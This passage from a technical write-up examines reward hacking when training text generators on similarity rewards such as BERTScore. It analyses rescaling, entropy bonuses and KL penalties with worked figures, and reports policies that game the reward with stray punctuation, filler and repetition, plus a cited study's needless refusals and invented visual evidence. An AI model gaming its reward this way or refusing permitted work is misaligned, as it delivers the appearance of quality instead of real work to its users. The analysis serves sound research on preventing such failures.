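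When BERTScore is combined with another reward, however, rescaling it can reverse the ranking of outputs. With $b = 0.83$, rescaling makes differences in BERTScore about six times as large but doesn't change differences in the other reward. The table shows an example with invented scores and an equal mixture of BERTScore and BLEU.

| Output | BERTScore | BLEU | Mixture | Mixture after rescaling |
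|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stray commas | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Clean | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.640 | 0.47 |

BLEU protects against the stray commas in the original mixture but not in the rescaled one. Rescaling BERTScore also reduces the influence of a fixed repetition penalty or a cross-entropy term in the loss, so anyone who rescales it in a mixture has to choose the other weights again. GRPO is an exception if BERTScore is the only reward, because dividing by the standard deviation almost completely cancels the rescaling.

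### Keeping the policy uncertain

The remaining remedies leave the similarity score alone and restrict the policy. One is entropy regularisation, another name for an entropy bonus like Schmidt and Hofmann's. Nicolson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *e-Health CSIRO at RRG24*, added it to self-critical training for a competition in writing chest X-ray reports. The entropy at one position, over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, is

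$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$$

Entropy regularisation was meant to keep the model's entropy high, so that it would not settle on a few common phrases. The printed loss adds $0.05\,H(\pi)$, but minimising that term would lower the entropy, so the sign is presumably a misprint. The reward was RadGraph F1, which uses no embedding similarity. On the hidden test set, entropy regularisation raised RadGraph F1 from 27.29 to 28.67 for findings and from 24.97 to 27.83 for impressions.

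The competition paper doesn't measure repetition. In the later CSIRO comparison, this system had an ARN of 97.7, slightly below the 98.2 of the group's 2023 system, which had no entropy term. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the entropy term reduced repetition. It doesn't show that the term increased repetition either, because the two systems also differ in training data and reward.

An entropy bonus is also unlikely to help much here, because entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token, not how varied the finished text is. A policy that chooses evenly between a full stop, a comma, "the" and "of" at every position has an entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.39, even though it writes only filler. A policy that is 95% sure of one sensible word and gives another the remaining 5% has an entropy of only 0.20. The bonus in the 2020 experiment didn't prevent templates with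 a random first word.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A KL penalty discourages the policy $\pi$ from drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. In its standard form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where KL is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the policy's outputs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this is

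$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The penalty is strongest against outputs that the starting model almost never writes. In the BERT-gram example, ten full stops score 0.35 more than a normal sentence. With $\beta = 0.04$, training makes the full stops about $e^{8.75}$, or 6,300, times as likely relative to the normal sentence. If the starting model writes them once in a billion outputs, the trained policy still writes them only about six times in a million.

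Occasional substitutions are much harder to prevent. In the same example, replacing one content word with a full stop raised the reward by about 0.04, which multiplies the odds of that replacement by $e$, or about 2.7. If the starting model did this in 10% of its sentences, the trained policy would do it in about 23%. A starting model already uses function words and punctuation more than other tokens, so adding a few more changes the policy only slightly.

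Published tests give little reason to rely on the KL penalty alone. Yao and colleagues used it with $\beta = 0.04$ in all their reward-design experiments, together with their repetition penalty, and a judge model still classified up to 48.1% of outputs as reward hacking. Most of the failures they describe are needless refusals and invented visual evidence, and they don't report repetition separately. The best evidence on repetition comes from Pang and colleagues, whose translation system kept repeating itself under a BLEURT reward even with a large KL penalty. The penalty might work better with BERTScore or BERT-grams, but no experiment described here varies its strength under either reward.
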